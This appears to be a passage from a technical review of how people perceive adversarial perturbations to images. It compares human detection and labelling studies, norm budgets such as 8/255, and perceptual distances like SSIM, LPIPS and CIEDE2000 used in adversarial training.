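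In a single-image task, participants are more like an inspector who checks incoming photographs without originals for comparison. They must decide whether a faint texture is adversarial noise or the result of a cheap camera or heavy compression. For this inspector, false alarms can matter more than hits. Suppose 100 out of 100,000 photographs contain a perturbation at 8/255. An inspector who performed like the participants in the study by Zhao and colleagues would catch about 27 of them but also flag about 6,900 unaltered photographs, so only about one in 250 flagged photographs would be adversarial.

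Redgrave and Czajka are too optimistic when they suggest that even untrained people could usually identify the cause of a model's failure at a perturbation budget of 8/255. Their participants had just seen examples of adversarial noise and knew that someone had perturbed many of the pictures. An operator who sees a model misclassify a bird may not think of looking for noise.

Liu and colleagues asked people to judge images both with and without the originals. They collected more than 30,000 judgements across six datasets and conclude that most of the 20 attacks they tested leave changes that people can see. However, ten of the 20 were backdoor attacks, in which the attacker secretly trains a model to respond to some trigger. Several of the triggers were visible patches, such as a black-and-white square. The overall conclusion therefore doesn't measure how visible noise is at 8/255, the default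 budget for the other ten attacks.

Most people who see an adversarial image would be casual viewers with no reason to suspect it. None of these studies tested casual viewers, because asking participants whether a picture was perturbed prompted them to look for perturbations. Casual viewers would presumably notice fewer. Researchers could test this by giving people an ordinary task, such as naming the bird in a photograph, and only afterwards asking whether anything looked odd. They could ask each person only once, since that person would then be on the lookout, so the study would need many participants.

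### What laboratory measurements would add

The studies above show how often a group of people detected perturbations in a set of images. A controlled experiment could instead measure a detection threshold for each photograph and each attack. Observers would compare the original with versions perturbed at a range of strengths in a forced-choice task. They would view the images on a calibrated screen from a fixed distance. With these thresholds, we could tell whether 8/255 is slightly above the threshold for most photographs or far above it for a few, which an overall hit rate can't show.

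Changing one condition at a time would also help explain why the studies of birds and of ImageNet pairs disagree. The studies differ in nearly every respect, so any explanation is partly guesswork. The same observers could judge the same perturbations with and without the original image, or for one second and then for as long as they liked. Including images with random noise of the same norm would show whether adversarial patterns are unusually easy or hard to see.

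Some recent work has made the procedure more uniform. For *Transferable Attack against Face Swapping in an Extended Space* (2026), a researcher explained the task to every participant, and they all practised on the same four images, two originals and two with obvious noise. They then rated 100 images, of which 25 were unaltered. But the rating scale combines how noticeable a perturbation is with how much it harms image quality, so the ratings can't be converted into a detection threshold. Asking people only how confident they are that an image is modified, as *SCOOTER* (2025) does, would be more useful, because researchers could calculate hits and false alarms at each level of confidence.

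Time is probably the main obstacle to measuring detection thresholds for adversarial perturbations. Berardino and colleagues used 120 trials to measure each threshold in their laboratory study. Testing three attacks on 20 photographs this way would require 60 thresholds, or 7,200 trials. At four seconds per trial, each observer would need eight hours to cover one screen at one viewing distance.

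## Invisible changes and changes that keep the label

A change to an image is imperceptible if an observer cannot tell the altered version from the original in a stated task. It is label-preserving if people would still put the altered version in the same class. Detection thresholds and the just-noticeable differences that Sen and colleagues measured concern only imperceptibility.

A norm budget can fail to keep changes invisible or to preserve the label, though researchers often expect it to do both. If a budget lets an attacker change what people think a picture shows, a model that gives the same answer for every image within the budget will sometimes be wrong.

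### Four combinations

| | People keep the label | People change the label |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible | A clear photograph of a dog in which one pixel changes by one code value | A blurry animal that about half of viewers call a cat and half a dog |
| Visible | A dog with a sticker or strong noise over part of the picture | A tennis ball that an editor has replaced with a strawberry |

Many practical attacks belong in the lower left cell. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) mentions fake eyeglasses, adversarial stickers and 3D-printed objects. Anyone can see the glasses, but they don't change who is wearing them. Changes in the lower right cell can be quite small in norm. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* suggests that removing a few important edges could alter what people see.

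The upper right cell can't be ruled out, because observers don't give the same answer every time. If they did, an argument from Elsayed and colleagues would rule it out: if adversarial examples were imperceptible by definition, nobody could make one for people, because a person who changes their answer has perceived something different.

Suppose a change to a picture of an animal has a sensitivity index (d′) of 0.5, and everything it adds makes the animal look more like a dog. Someone who had to pick the altered picture from two would be right about 64% of the time, which is below the common 75% threshold. If 45% of viewers called the original a dog and the rest called it a cat, about 65% would call the altered version a dog, so the majority label would change. If only 2% had called the original a dog, the share would rise to about 6%, and the majority label would stay the same.

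Borderline images like this must exist, because an editor could turn a photograph of a cat into one of a dog in steps that each change one entry by one code value. No single step would be visible, but the majority label would have to change at one of them. So no budget can preserve the label of every possible image, and the practical question is how many images in a dataset are close to a border between labels.

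### What an attacker needs

*On the Robustness of Domain Constraints* (2021) says that researchers use norms either as a stand-in for human perception or as a somewhat arbitrary limit on what the attacker can do. Real attackers face other limits, and few need their changes to be strictly invisible.

Someone who wants to get a banned picture past an automatic filter needs viewers to recognise what it shows. The change therefore has to keep the label, but it can be visible, like grain or a coloured border, unless a moderator also checks the picture. Stickers on a stop sign that drivers can still read are also visible changes that keep the label.

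Sharif and colleagues note that if someone wears a disguise to fool a face recognition camera at an airport, a guard who recognises the disguise can stop them. The disguise must therefore look ordinary, but it need not be invisible, since the guard has no undisguised version for comparison. A change must be strictly invisible mainly when someone can compare the altered picture with the original, or when the attacker wants the picture to look untouched to a person who knows it well.

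Some attacks need neither property. Sharif and colleagues mention images that mean nothing to people but that a machine reads as street signs.

Adversarial training requires that changes within the budget keep the label, whether or not people can see them. It rewards a model for giving the original answer everywhere within the budget, which makes sense only if that answer remains correct.

### Equal norms, different labels

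Sharif and colleagues tested whether people still give an image the same label after a change with a small norm. They ran three online studies, one for each common norm, with 399 people in total. Participants chose one of ten labels for each of 25 images, which were either MNIST digits or CIFAR-10 photographs. Each person saw one of three kinds of image: unaltered ones, adversarial ones made to fool only a model, or ones changed by a similar amount, as measured by the norm, to fool both the model and people.

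For the digits, a member of the team drew the third kind by hand in a photo editor, changing as few pixels as possible while watching the model's answer. For the photographs, the researchers used similar attacks to make both altered versions. They used SSIM, a computed measure of image similarity, to make one version more similar to the original and the other less similar.

| Images and norm | Size of change | Correct, unaltered | Correct, altered to fool the model | Correct, altered to fool both |
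|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L0 | About 4.5% to 5% of pixels | 95% | 97% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 6 | 93% | 89% | 57% |
| CIFAR-10, L-infinity | 0.1, or 25.5 code values | 91% | 79% | 36% |

When about 35 pixels of a digit were changed, people gave the original label only 3% of the time, and they were nearly as confident as people who saw unaltered digits. The MNIST budget described earlier, 14.5% of pixels, allows more than three times as many changes. That is enough to turn some images of one digit into existing images of another. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, gives an example of a 3 and a 7 that differ in only 63 pixels, or 8% of the image.

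The photographs are less relevant to the standard budgets because the changes to them were larger. An L2 norm of 6 is 12 times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, and an L∞ norm of 0.1 is more than three times the budget of 8/255. Sharif and colleagues acknowledge that it might be impossible to fool people with smaller changes.

They also describe images made to fool only the model as "imperceptible", although they never asked whether people could see the changes. They reasoned correctly that if two groups, each shown one version of a picture, disagree about what it shows, the versions must look different. But they also took agreement as a sign that the versions look alike, which is a weak inference. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* made the same inference from people's correct readings of altered digits. An L2 norm of 6 in a 32×32 image is a root-mean-square change of about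 28 code values. People would almost certainly notice a change that large beside the original, but they still named 89% of the pictures correctly.

### Digits that change while the model's answer stays

A typical adversarial example changes the model's answer while people keep theirs. An invariance-based adversarial example does the reverse: people change their answer and the model doesn't. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, made such examples from MNIST digits without consulting any model:

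1. Take a digit, such as an 8, and gather training images of other digits.
2. Rotate, shift, stretch and resize those images slightly, which should not change what they show.
3. Find one that is close to the 8 in the chosen norm, such as a well-aligned 3.
4. Change the 8 to look more like the 3. For L-infinity, move each pixel as far towards the 3 as the budget allows. For L0, copy only the groups of pixels that matter.

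The successful L0 examples changed about 26 pixels on average. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, extended the work to a larger L-infinity budget and added images that one of the researchers had altered by hand. Forty people labelled the results:

| Change | Digits that people relabelled |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
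| L0, automatic | 55% |
| L-infinity 0.3, automatic | 21% |
| L-infinity 0.3, by hand | 26% |
| L-infinity 0.4, automatic | 37% |
| L-infinity 0.4, by hand | 88% |

The figure of 55% may be too high. Tramèr and colleagues say it counts digits for which at least 70% of people agreed on a new label. But they report that 34 of the 100 digits kept their label and 18 produced no consensus, which leaves only 48. Jacobsen and colleagues give 48 in their text, and 14 instead of 21 for L-infinity at 0.3. The higher figures probably include digits for which the new label was just the most common answer.

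Even 14% is a serious problem for a budget of 0.3, the standard one for MNIST. Within that budget, an attacker can draw a faint stroke that people read as part of the digit. Comparing only real digits can make 0.3 look safe. In *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, the closest pair of different digits by L1 norm, a 7 and a 9, has an L-infinity distance of almost 1, because some pixels have ink in one and none in the other.

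A model trained to resist changes of 0.3 agreed with people on none of the relabelled digits at that budget, while an ordinary model agreed on 33%. This comparison uses only about 20 images, and in the earlier study the ordinary model also agreed with people on none of them. Tramèr and colleagues found better evidence by training a series of models with budgets from 0 to 0.4. The larger the training budget, the less often the model agreed with people on these images.

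They also tested a model whose designers had proved that, for 87% of MNIST test images, no change of up to 0.4 could alter its correct answer. On the 100 digits altered automatically at 0.4, the model gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with people only 63% of the time. On the 50 digits altered by hand, it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing would. The proof is correct, but it guarantees an unchanged answer, which is a fault when the digit itself has changed.

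Constructing an ideal measure of distance to replace Lp norms would be as hard as solving the whole classification problem. Tramèr and colleagues consider a measure under which every image is closer to all images of its own class than to any image of another class. With such a measure and one labelled example of each class, anyone could classify a new image by finding the nearest example.

A model's answer can also stay the same after much larger changes. In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) altered CIFAR-10 photographs by an L2 norm of 16, which is 32 times the usual budget, without changing the model's answer. A second network not used in the attack recognised only 48.5% of the altered images. Random noise of equal norm reduced its accuracy further, to about 15%, presumably because the attack had to preserve whatever the first model relied on. The human pilot had only five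 participants, so the second network's accuracy is a stand-in for human judgements.

### People's accuracy at 8/255

MNIST is a simple dataset with an unusually large budget, so the same thing may not happen with photographs at 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained a CIFAR-10 model that was the most robust of its time. They attacked all 10,000 test images at 8/255, and the model misclassified 2,629 of them. Three members of the team then labelled both the attacked and the unaltered versions of those 2,629 images.

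Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that people would classify 90.46% of the attacked test set correctly. They assume that people would be right about all 7,371 images that the model classified correctly. The estimate therefore implies that people would classify about 1,675 of the other 2,629 images correctly, or 64%.

They attribute the missing 10% or so to images that no longer fit their labels, but people also made mistakes on the unaltered versions. Accuracy on the attacked images was about 25 points lower than on the originals, so people must have named about 89% of the originals correctly. The errors then divide roughly as follows:

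| | Images | Share of the test set |
|---|---|---|
| Errors on attacked images | 954 | 9.5% |
| Errors on the same images before the attack | About 300 | 3% |
| Difference | About 660 | 6.6% |

About a third of the shortfall would therefore have occurred without any attack. Raters were also instructed to label each attacked image before its original. Seeing the image a second time may have helped them label the original correctly, which would make the attack seem more harmful than it was. On the other hand, people would probably mislabel some of the remaining 7,371 images.

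The team also assessed images individually, adding GPT-4, an AI model that can interpret pictures, as a fourth rater. They accepted an image as valid if at least two of the four raters named it correctly, or if one person did with high confidence. This left 727 invalid images. In about 280 of these (39%), most of the people made the same wrong choice as the model. One was a horse that had come to look like a dog. The other invalid images showed nothing clearly recognisable.

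If some images no longer match their labels, no model that classifies images as people do can score 100% at this budget. Bartoldson and colleagues also extrapolated from many training runs and predicted that accuracy would level off near 90%, even with unlimited computing power. This prediction agrees well with the human estimate, but that may be partly luck, since the human estimate comes from three people and from attacks on a single model. The 90% figure is not a strict ceiling, because a model could score higher by labeling a picture "horse" when people now see a dog, the same fault that Tramèr and colleagues found with digits.

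### Small shifts in forced choices

Other experiments have looked for effects on people that are too weak to change how they label an image. Elsayed and colleagues showed people photographs for about 65 milliseconds, followed by patterns that cut short further processing, and asked them to choose between two classes, such as cat and dog. They used a budget of 32 code values, which they considered noticeable but too small to change the class chosen by someone with unlimited time.

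*Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports results from what appears to be the same experiment. People's error rate was 4 to 9 percentage points higher when the perturbation pushed the picture towards the wrong class than when the researchers turned the same perturbation upside down before adding it. With unlimited time, another group of 50 people still made errors on 13.5% of the cat and dog pictures with the original perturbation, compared with 8.9% of those with the upside-down version. At this size, the perturbation may simply have hidden important details.

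Veerabadran and colleagues then tried budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 code values in experiments with about 390 people each. Participants looked at two altered versions of the same photograph for as long as they liked and had to choose, for example, which looked more like a cat. In one experiment, the researchers had pushed one version towards "cat" and the other towards a different class, such as "truck", when the original photograph showed neither class.

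In that experiment, people's choices matched the attack's prediction 52% of the time at a budget of 2, compared with 50% by chance. A neural network that had not been used to make the perturbations matched it 85.3% of the time. The effect on people grew with the budget but remained small, averaging about 5 to 7 percentage points above chance across all four budgets.

People's forced choices can shift without their labels changing. Someone who must decide which of two omelettes looks more like a cat can be swayed by a hint of fur and still be certain that both are omelettes. In the simplest model, 52% correct corresponds to a d′ of about 0.07. On the scale of the earlier cat and dog example, a shift of that size would raise the share of viewers who say "dog" from 50% to about 53% for a picture that divides them evenly, and from 2% to about 2.4% for a clear cat. When Veerabadran and colleagues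 asked people to classify single pictures, the participants made few errors even at a budget of 16.

Laidlaw and colleagues found that people reported changes at a budget of 2 barely more often than they reported changes that did not exist. A perturbation can apparently influence a group's choices slightly even when hardly anyone would say the picture had changed.

### Perturbations from robust models

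How a perturbation affects people depends heavily on the model used to produce it. *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts* (Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo, 2023) compared attacks on an ordinary network with attacks on adversarially trained versions of it. People recruited through Mechanical Turk saw each 224×224 photograph for 200 milliseconds and chose one of nine categories, such as dog, bird or crab.

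At an L2 norm of 30, the results were as follows:

- Random noise left people's recognition largely intact.
- Perturbations from the ordinary network also had little effect.
- With perturbations from a network trained at a budget of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category.

When the researchers changed a picture to make people choose a particular wrong category, people chose it 60% of the time, compared with about 11% for random guessing. The same photograph of a dog could therefore be changed so that most people called it a bird, or so that most called it a fish. Showing the pictures for 100 to 800 milliseconds made little difference, so the effect does not depend on an extremely brief glimpse. The experiments didn't test people who could look at a picture for as long as they liked.

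This is a changed label in the full sense, and the changes to the image are probably easy to see. An L2 norm of 30 is a root-mean-square change of about 20 code values. Noise of that size looks like grain over a dog, but an attack with the same L2 budget on the robust network, which resists fine noise, adds parts of another animal.

Bartoldson and colleagues may also have found so many mislabelled pictures partly because they attacked an exceptionally robust model. Attacks on a weaker model might have left more of the labels correct.

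### Do natural images change class at small budgets?

A defender of norm budgets could accept all this and reply that natural images rarely change class at the budgets people really use. Many of the most dramatic examples do involve much larger changes:

| Images | Change | Relative to the usual budget | Effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues | L-infinity 0.3 | Equal | New label for 14% to 21% of digits altered automatically |
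| CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues | L-infinity 8/255 | Equal | About 6.6% more errors across the test set |
| CIFAR-10, Sharif and colleagues | L-infinity 0.1 | 3 times | 36% correct |
| CIFAR-10, Sharif and colleagues | L2 of 6 | 12 times | 57% correct |
| Larger photographs, Veerabadran and colleagues | L-infinity 16/255 | 4 times | Few errors |
| ImageNet, Gaziv and colleagues | L2 of 30 | 10 times | About 10% still matched the original category |

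Tramèr and colleagues give another example that depends on a large norm. They replaced a goldfinch in an ImageNet photograph with a pineapple, a change with an L2 norm of 19, whereas the usual ImageNet budget is 3. They argue that small objects make such replacements possible in any image dataset. But if replacing an object changes each colour value by half of its range, a norm of 19 is enough to replace about 480 pixels and a norm of 3 only 12, and few photographs have a label that depends on an object that small.

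For CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the reply is only partly right. Most images keep their label, but about 3% seem to lose it if we count only pictures that clearly show the wrong class, and about 7% if we count all the extra errors. Some of these images were probably borderline before the attack, since people also mislabelled about one in nine of the originals. A new group of raters could label the originals first to test whether the attack mainly affects pictures that people already disagree about.

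The reply is more convincing for ImageNet at 4/255, because none of these studies found a changed label at that size. The low error rate at 16/255 is weaker support than it seems, because the perturbations in that experiment did not come from networks chosen for robustness. When Gaziv and colleagues used a robust network, people began choosing the intended wrong category more than 10% of the time at an L2 norm of only about 9. In a 224×224 image, changing every entry by 4/255 gives an L2 norm of 6.1, and changing every entry by 8/255 gives 12.2. The comparison is rough, because an L-infinity attack can't concentrate its changes as an L2 attack can, but it suggests that doubling the ImageNet budget could start to change what people see in some photographs.

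## Perceptual distances as replacements for pixel norms

Instead of a pixel norm, researchers can limit an attack's changes with a perceptual distance, a computed measure of difference meant to follow human judgement. They replace ‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε with d(x, x′) ≤ ε, where d is the perceptual distance, and keep the rest of the setup. Most candidates come from work on image compression and computer graphics, where engineers also need to know what people will notice. Each fixes some of the problems with pixel norms but not others.

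### Structural similarity

SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares two images, usually in greyscale, through a small window that moves across both. Sen and colleagues used a window 7 pixels wide. Within each window, the formula uses the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each image, and the covariance σₓᵧ between them:

SSIM = (2μₓμᵧ + C₁)/(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁) × (2σₓσᵧ + C₂)/(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂) × (σₓᵧ + C₃)/(σₓσᵧ + C₃)

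The first factor compares brightness, the second compares contrast, and the third compares where the light and dark parts fall. The constants keep the result stable when the other terms are close to zero. Researchers average the window scores over the image, and because identical windows score 1, they use 1 − SSIM as a distance.

Unlike a pixel norm, SSIM depends on the image beneath the change. Suppose every pixel in a window with a mean of 128 goes up or down by 8 at random. With the usual constants (6.5, 58.5 and 29.3), 1 − SSIM is about 0.52 if the window is plain grey, but only 0.02 if it already has a texture with a standard deviation of 40. This resembles masking, though SSIM may reproduce masking less well than the example suggests. In *Evaluating quality metrics through the lenses of psychophysical measurements of low-level vision*, Hammou, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested 34 measures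 on laboratory patterns and found that SSIM's response to an added pattern depended little on the contrast of the background.

SSIM also responds more strongly to fine patterns than to coarse ones, which is almost the opposite of how people respond. The two gratings from the section on contrast sensitivity had equal norms and cycles of 30 and 6 pixels. A 7-pixel SSIM window covers a whole cycle of the finer grating but less than a quarter of a cycle of the coarser one, which looks nearly flat inside it. 1 − SSIM is therefore about 0.12 for the finer grating and 0.02 for the coarser one, although people should find the coarser one much easier to detect. Hammou and colleagues also found that SSIM was most sensitive to the finest patterns. MS-SSIM, a version that repeats the comparison at several scales, came closer to human sensitivity.

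### Distances inside a neural network

LPIPS (Learned Perceptual Image Patch Similarity) compares images by their effect on a neural network, usually one trained to classify photographs:

1. Run both images through the network and record the activations, the numbers that its layers produce.
2. At each position in each layer, scale the list of activations to a length of 1.
3. Multiply each activation by a weight, subtract one image's values from the other's, and square the differences.
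4. Average over positions and add up the layers.

As a formula, in the notation of *E-LPIPS* (2019), this is

d(x, y) = Σₗ 1/(HₗWₗ) · Σᵢⱼ ‖wₗ ⊙ (x̂ˡᵢⱼ − ŷˡᵢⱼ)‖²

where Hₗ and Wₗ are the height and width of layer l, the hats mark scaled activations, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry.

The weights come from human judgements. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) showed workers on Mechanical Turk a 64×64 patch of a photograph and two distorted versions, and asked which version was closer to the original. The workers made about 484,000 choices. The distortions included noise, blur, colour shifts, warping, compression and errors made by image-processing networks. Network activations matched people's choices far better than older measures such as SSIM, even when the networks had been trained on other tasks. Untrained networks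 did much worse. Zhang and colleagues also fitted a function directly to the human choices, but it did not generalise well.

Laidlaw and colleagues used the same/different study described earlier to test whether LPIPS also works for adversarial perturbations. For each attack and budget, they compared the average LPIPS distance with the share of pairs that people called different. With AlexNet as the network, the correlation was 0.94, higher than for L2 or SSIM. Their version of LPIPS omits the weights and takes the square root of the sum, so its values are not interchangeable with those from the original formula.

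The correlation of 0.94 is high, but it is based on averages that each cover roughly 130 pairs. Averaging hides differences between photographs, such as a perturbation that is visible in the sky but not in a lawn. The correlation is also a poor guide to visibility at any one budget. Two of the seven attacks used LPIPS itself as the limit. At the same limit of 0.5, people called 9% of pairs different for one attack and 27% for the other. Given the study's false-alarm rate of 4.1%, these rates correspond to d′ values of about 0.4 and 1.1.

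### Distances between colours

Equal steps in red, green and blue values can produce very unequal changes in colour. *Color and Edge-Aware Adversarial Image Perturbations* (2020) illustrates this with a pure blue field. Adding a fifth of the full range to the red channel changes the colour by a distance of 3.0 in CIELAB, a colour space designed to follow perception, while adding the same amount to the green channel changes it by 17.2.

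CIEDE2000 is a more accurate formula from the International Commission on Illumination. It separates the difference between two colours into lightness (L), chroma or colourfulness (C), and hue (H):

ΔE = √[(ΔL/S_L)² + (ΔC/S_C)² + (ΔH/S_H)² + R·(ΔC/S_C)·(ΔH/S_H)]

The scaling terms S and R depend on the colours and come from large studies with people. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020), people generally cannot see a colour difference with a value below about 1 in this formula, can see one between 1 and 2 if they look closely, and notice one between 2 and 10 at a glance.

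Zhao, Liu and Larson (2019), in *Towards Large yet Imperceptible Adversarial Image Perturbations with Perceptual Color Distance*, built attacks that minimise this difference instead of a pixel norm. Their example is a bright green patch with red, green and blue values of 15, 240 and 15. Noise of up to ±15 is visible in the green channel but not in the blue. On an sRGB screen, the noise in the green channel covers a range of luminance equal to about 18% of white, compared with less than 0.1% for the blue channel.

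On 1,000 photographs, their most effective attack had an average L-infinity norm of 17 code values, compared with 7.6 for an efficient attack that minimises L2. Its L2 norm was also larger, at 1.13 compared with 0.82. But its total colour difference, calculated as the L2 norm of the colour differences at each pixel, was smaller, at 57 compared with 112.

It is less clear whether this made the changes harder to see. The photographs were 299×299 pixels, so dividing the totals by 299 gives root-mean-square differences of about 0.37 and 0.19 per pixel, both well below 1. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the benefit may be small when perturbations are already small, and expect it to matter more for attacks that make a classifier very confident in the wrong answer. They support this with printed examples, not a study with observers. They also found that the method works poorly in smooth areas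 with little colour, such as a grey sky.

A colour-difference formula treats each pixel separately, so rearranging the altered pixels on a plain background doesn't change the total. Broad stripes and fine noise can therefore have the same colour difference. In tests by Hammou and colleagues, CIEDE2000 responded equally to all spatial frequencies, like a measure based on squared pixel errors.

### Models that include the screen

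Visible-difference predictors such as HDR-VDP-3 and ColorVideoVDP are based on models of human vision. They accept images in physical units, with luminance in candelas per square metre and size in degrees of visual angle, so the same file can give different results for a dim phone and a bright monitor. SSIM and LPIPS take only the pixel values, so their results don't depend on the display.

To compare such programs with other measures, Hammou and colleagues used each measure as if it were an observer. They gave it a background with and without a faint pattern, varied the pattern's contrast, and checked whether its output rose in step with multiples of the human threshold. They assumed a screen with a peak of 100 candelas per square metre and about 60 pixels per degree. A perfect match would score 1:

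| Measure | Patterns on plain grey | Masking by a grating | Masking by noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared pixel error (PSNR) | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| SSIM | 0.06 | 0.48 | 0.57 |
| MS-SSIM | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| CIEDE2000 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.47 |
| LPIPS with AlexNet | 0.39 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| LPIPS with VGG | 0.29 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| HDR-VDP-3 | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| ColorVideoVDP | 0.89 | 0.70 | 0.57 |

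LPIPS handles masking well, although it was not trained on masking experiments. It does worse than squared pixel error on plain backgrounds, where perturbations are easiest to see. HDR-VDP-3 is the only measure in the table that does fairly well on all three tests.

ColorVideoVDP's score of 0.89 is partly circular because the program uses castleCSF to estimate contrast sensitivity, and the researchers also used castleCSF as the human standard for that test. The team included a developer of both ColorVideoVDP and castleCSF. None of the 34 measures reproduced contrast constancy, the tendency of strong patterns to look similar in contrast at any spatial frequency, so a program that predicts thresholds well may still mispredict how conspicuous a large perturbation looks.

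### Why two studies of people disagree

Fezza, Bakhti and colleagues (2019), in *Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification*, collected human ratings of adversarial images under laboratory conditions. They applied six attacks at five strengths each to 12 ImageNet photographs, producing 360 altered images. Eighteen observers viewed each altered image beside its original from a distance of about seven times the picture's height (roughly 37 pixels per degree). They rated the change from 1 (very annoying) to 5 (imperceptible).

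The researchers then compared the average ratings with three norms and 15 image-quality measures. The table shows some of the results. Rank correlation depends only on the order of the images, while linear correlation also depends on how well a fitted curve converts each measure into ratings.

| Measure | Rank correlation | Linear correlation |
|---|---|---|
| MAD (Most Apparent Distortion) | 0.973 | 0.977 |
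| PSNR | 0.958 | 0.962 |
| L2 | 0.958 | 0.914 |
| SSIM | 0.939 | 0.936 |
| L0 | 0.915 | 0.885 |
| L-infinity | 0.645 | 0.517 |

Fezza and colleagues conclude that norms are unsuitable and that the quality measures are a solid alternative. Their results support this for L-infinity, but much less for L2. By rank correlation, only one of the 15 quality measures, MAD, did better than L2. PSNR tied with L2 because, for images of equal size, PSNR is the L2 norm on another scale. The gap between the linear correlations of PSNR and L2 must therefore come from the curve fitting.

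The study by Sen and colleagues seems to contradict both this result and the success of LPIPS. Participants adjusted a perturbation until it was just noticeable. Across the resulting images, SSIM and network activations varied more than the pixel L3 norm did, so they fitted the human thresholds worse.

Much of the conflict comes from what the studies measured. The laboratory study varied the strength setting of the fast gradient sign method by a factor of 200, and almost any measure will rank strong noise above faint noise. Suppose half of the attacks needed three times the norm of the other half to be equally visible. If their strengths were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale over a 200-fold range, the correlation between log norm and log visibility would still be about 0.94. The arrow-key experiment removes this advantage because every image in it is just noticeable, so a good measure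 should give them all the same value.

The laboratory study and the arrow-key experiment also used different distortions. All six attacks in the laboratory study used the gradients of one network and mostly added noise, whereas the arrow-key experiment included scattered red dots, squares and a change that made the whole picture look washed out. Pixel norms predict visibility reasonably well when the patterns are similar, as Berardino and colleagues found with random noise.

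The washed-out picture shows how SSIM can fail. In a dark area, this change raises all pixels equally and leaves local contrast unchanged. Raising a dark grey area from 64 to 73.5 gives a 1 − SSIM of only about 0.01, while random noise of ±4 on plain grey gives about 0.21. Yet these sizes match the median strengths at which people noticed the two kinds of change, which were 9.5 code values for the whole-image change and about 4 for the one-step attack on the panda.

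Sen and colleagues' network comparison does not test LPIPS, because it used only the last hidden layer of Inception V3, without LPIPS's scaling or earlier layers. They had also made the two adversarial perturbations to fool that network, so distances taken from it exaggerate these changes. On the macaw, the median distance at the human threshold was 13.6 for the many-step attack and 1.8 for scattered red dots.

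Their ranking of the measures also has a weakness, because it favours the measure with the smallest spread after scaling. Squaring a distance would usually shrink that spread without improving how well the measure agrees with people. For example, thresholds between 1% and 2% of the distance from the photograph to a black image would become 0.01% to 0.04%. The experiment is good evidence that SSIM does not give a constant threshold, but weaker evidence that L3 is better.

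### Training with a perceptual budget

If LPIPS gives similar values to equally visible changes of different kinds, a model trained to resist all changes within an LPIPS budget might also resist attacks that were not used in training. Laidlaw and colleagues call this method perceptual adversarial training, and it works like ordinary adversarial training except that the budget is measured in LPIPS.

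Finding the most damaging changes within that budget is harder than with a pixel norm, where an attack can simply trim each entry to the limit. One of their attacks therefore allows the search to leave the budget, but at a price. It looks for the altered image x′ that maximises

Loss(x′) − λ·max(0, d(x, x′) − ε)

If the result exceeds the budget, the attack multiplies λ by 10 and repeats the search. Training uses a faster version that raises λ during a single search and may slightly exceed the budget.

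They tested the method on ImageNet-100, a set of 100 ImageNet classes, against five attacks that it had not used in training. The last column gives the share of images on which the model withstood all five:

| Training | Unaltered images | L-infinity, 4/255 | L2 | JPEG data | Pixel shifts | Recolouring | All five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.4% | 0% |
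| L-infinity | 81.7% | 55.7% | 3.7% | 10.8% | 4.6% | 37.5% | 0.5% |
| L2 | 75.3% | 46.1% | 41.0% | 56.6% | 22.8% | 31.2% | 12.3% |
| LPIPS | 72.6% | 45.0% | 37.7% | 53.0% | 51.3% | 45.1% | 32.5% |

The model trained with LPIPS did slightly worse than the L2 model against three of the attacks, but much better against pixel shifts and recolouring. A pixel norm would need a very large budget to cover those two, because they can change many pixel values by a large amount without being very visible.

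On CIFAR-10, the gain over models trained directly on several attacks was smaller. The best of these withstood all four test attacks on 21.4% of images and classified 84.0% of unaltered images correctly. One LPIPS-trained model scored 21.9% and 82.4% without having trained on any of the four attacks. A second reached 27.8%, but its accuracy on unaltered images fell to 71.6%. Against L-infinity attacks with a budget of 8/255, this second model scored 28.7%, compared with 49.0% for a model trained on that budget.

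### When the distance becomes a target

A distance can match people's judgements of ordinary distortions and still fail when an attacker optimises against it. *Demiguise Attack* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2021) compares attacks that use PSNR, SSIM or LPIPS to keep the altered image close to the original. With SSIM, much of the noise ended up along the edges of the image, probably because SSIM is computed over a sliding window. A 7×7 window that stays inside the image covers a central pixel in 49 positions but a corner pixel in only one, so changes near the border affect the SSIM score less.

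With LPIPS, the perturbations were large and sometimes resembled a change in lighting or contrast. Wang and colleagues call them imperceptible on the basis of example images, but people comparing such an image with the original might well notice the change in lighting. The two LPIPS attacks also had different detection rates, 27% and 9%, which suggests that some attacks produce visible changes that LPIPS underestimates.

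*E-LPIPS* combines LPIPS distances over many random transformations of the images to make such searches harder. An attacker has to find a change that keeps the distance small under all of them, instead of exploiting one network's response to one exact arrangement of pixels. This may remove some weaknesses, but it doesn't add information about the screen or the viewer.

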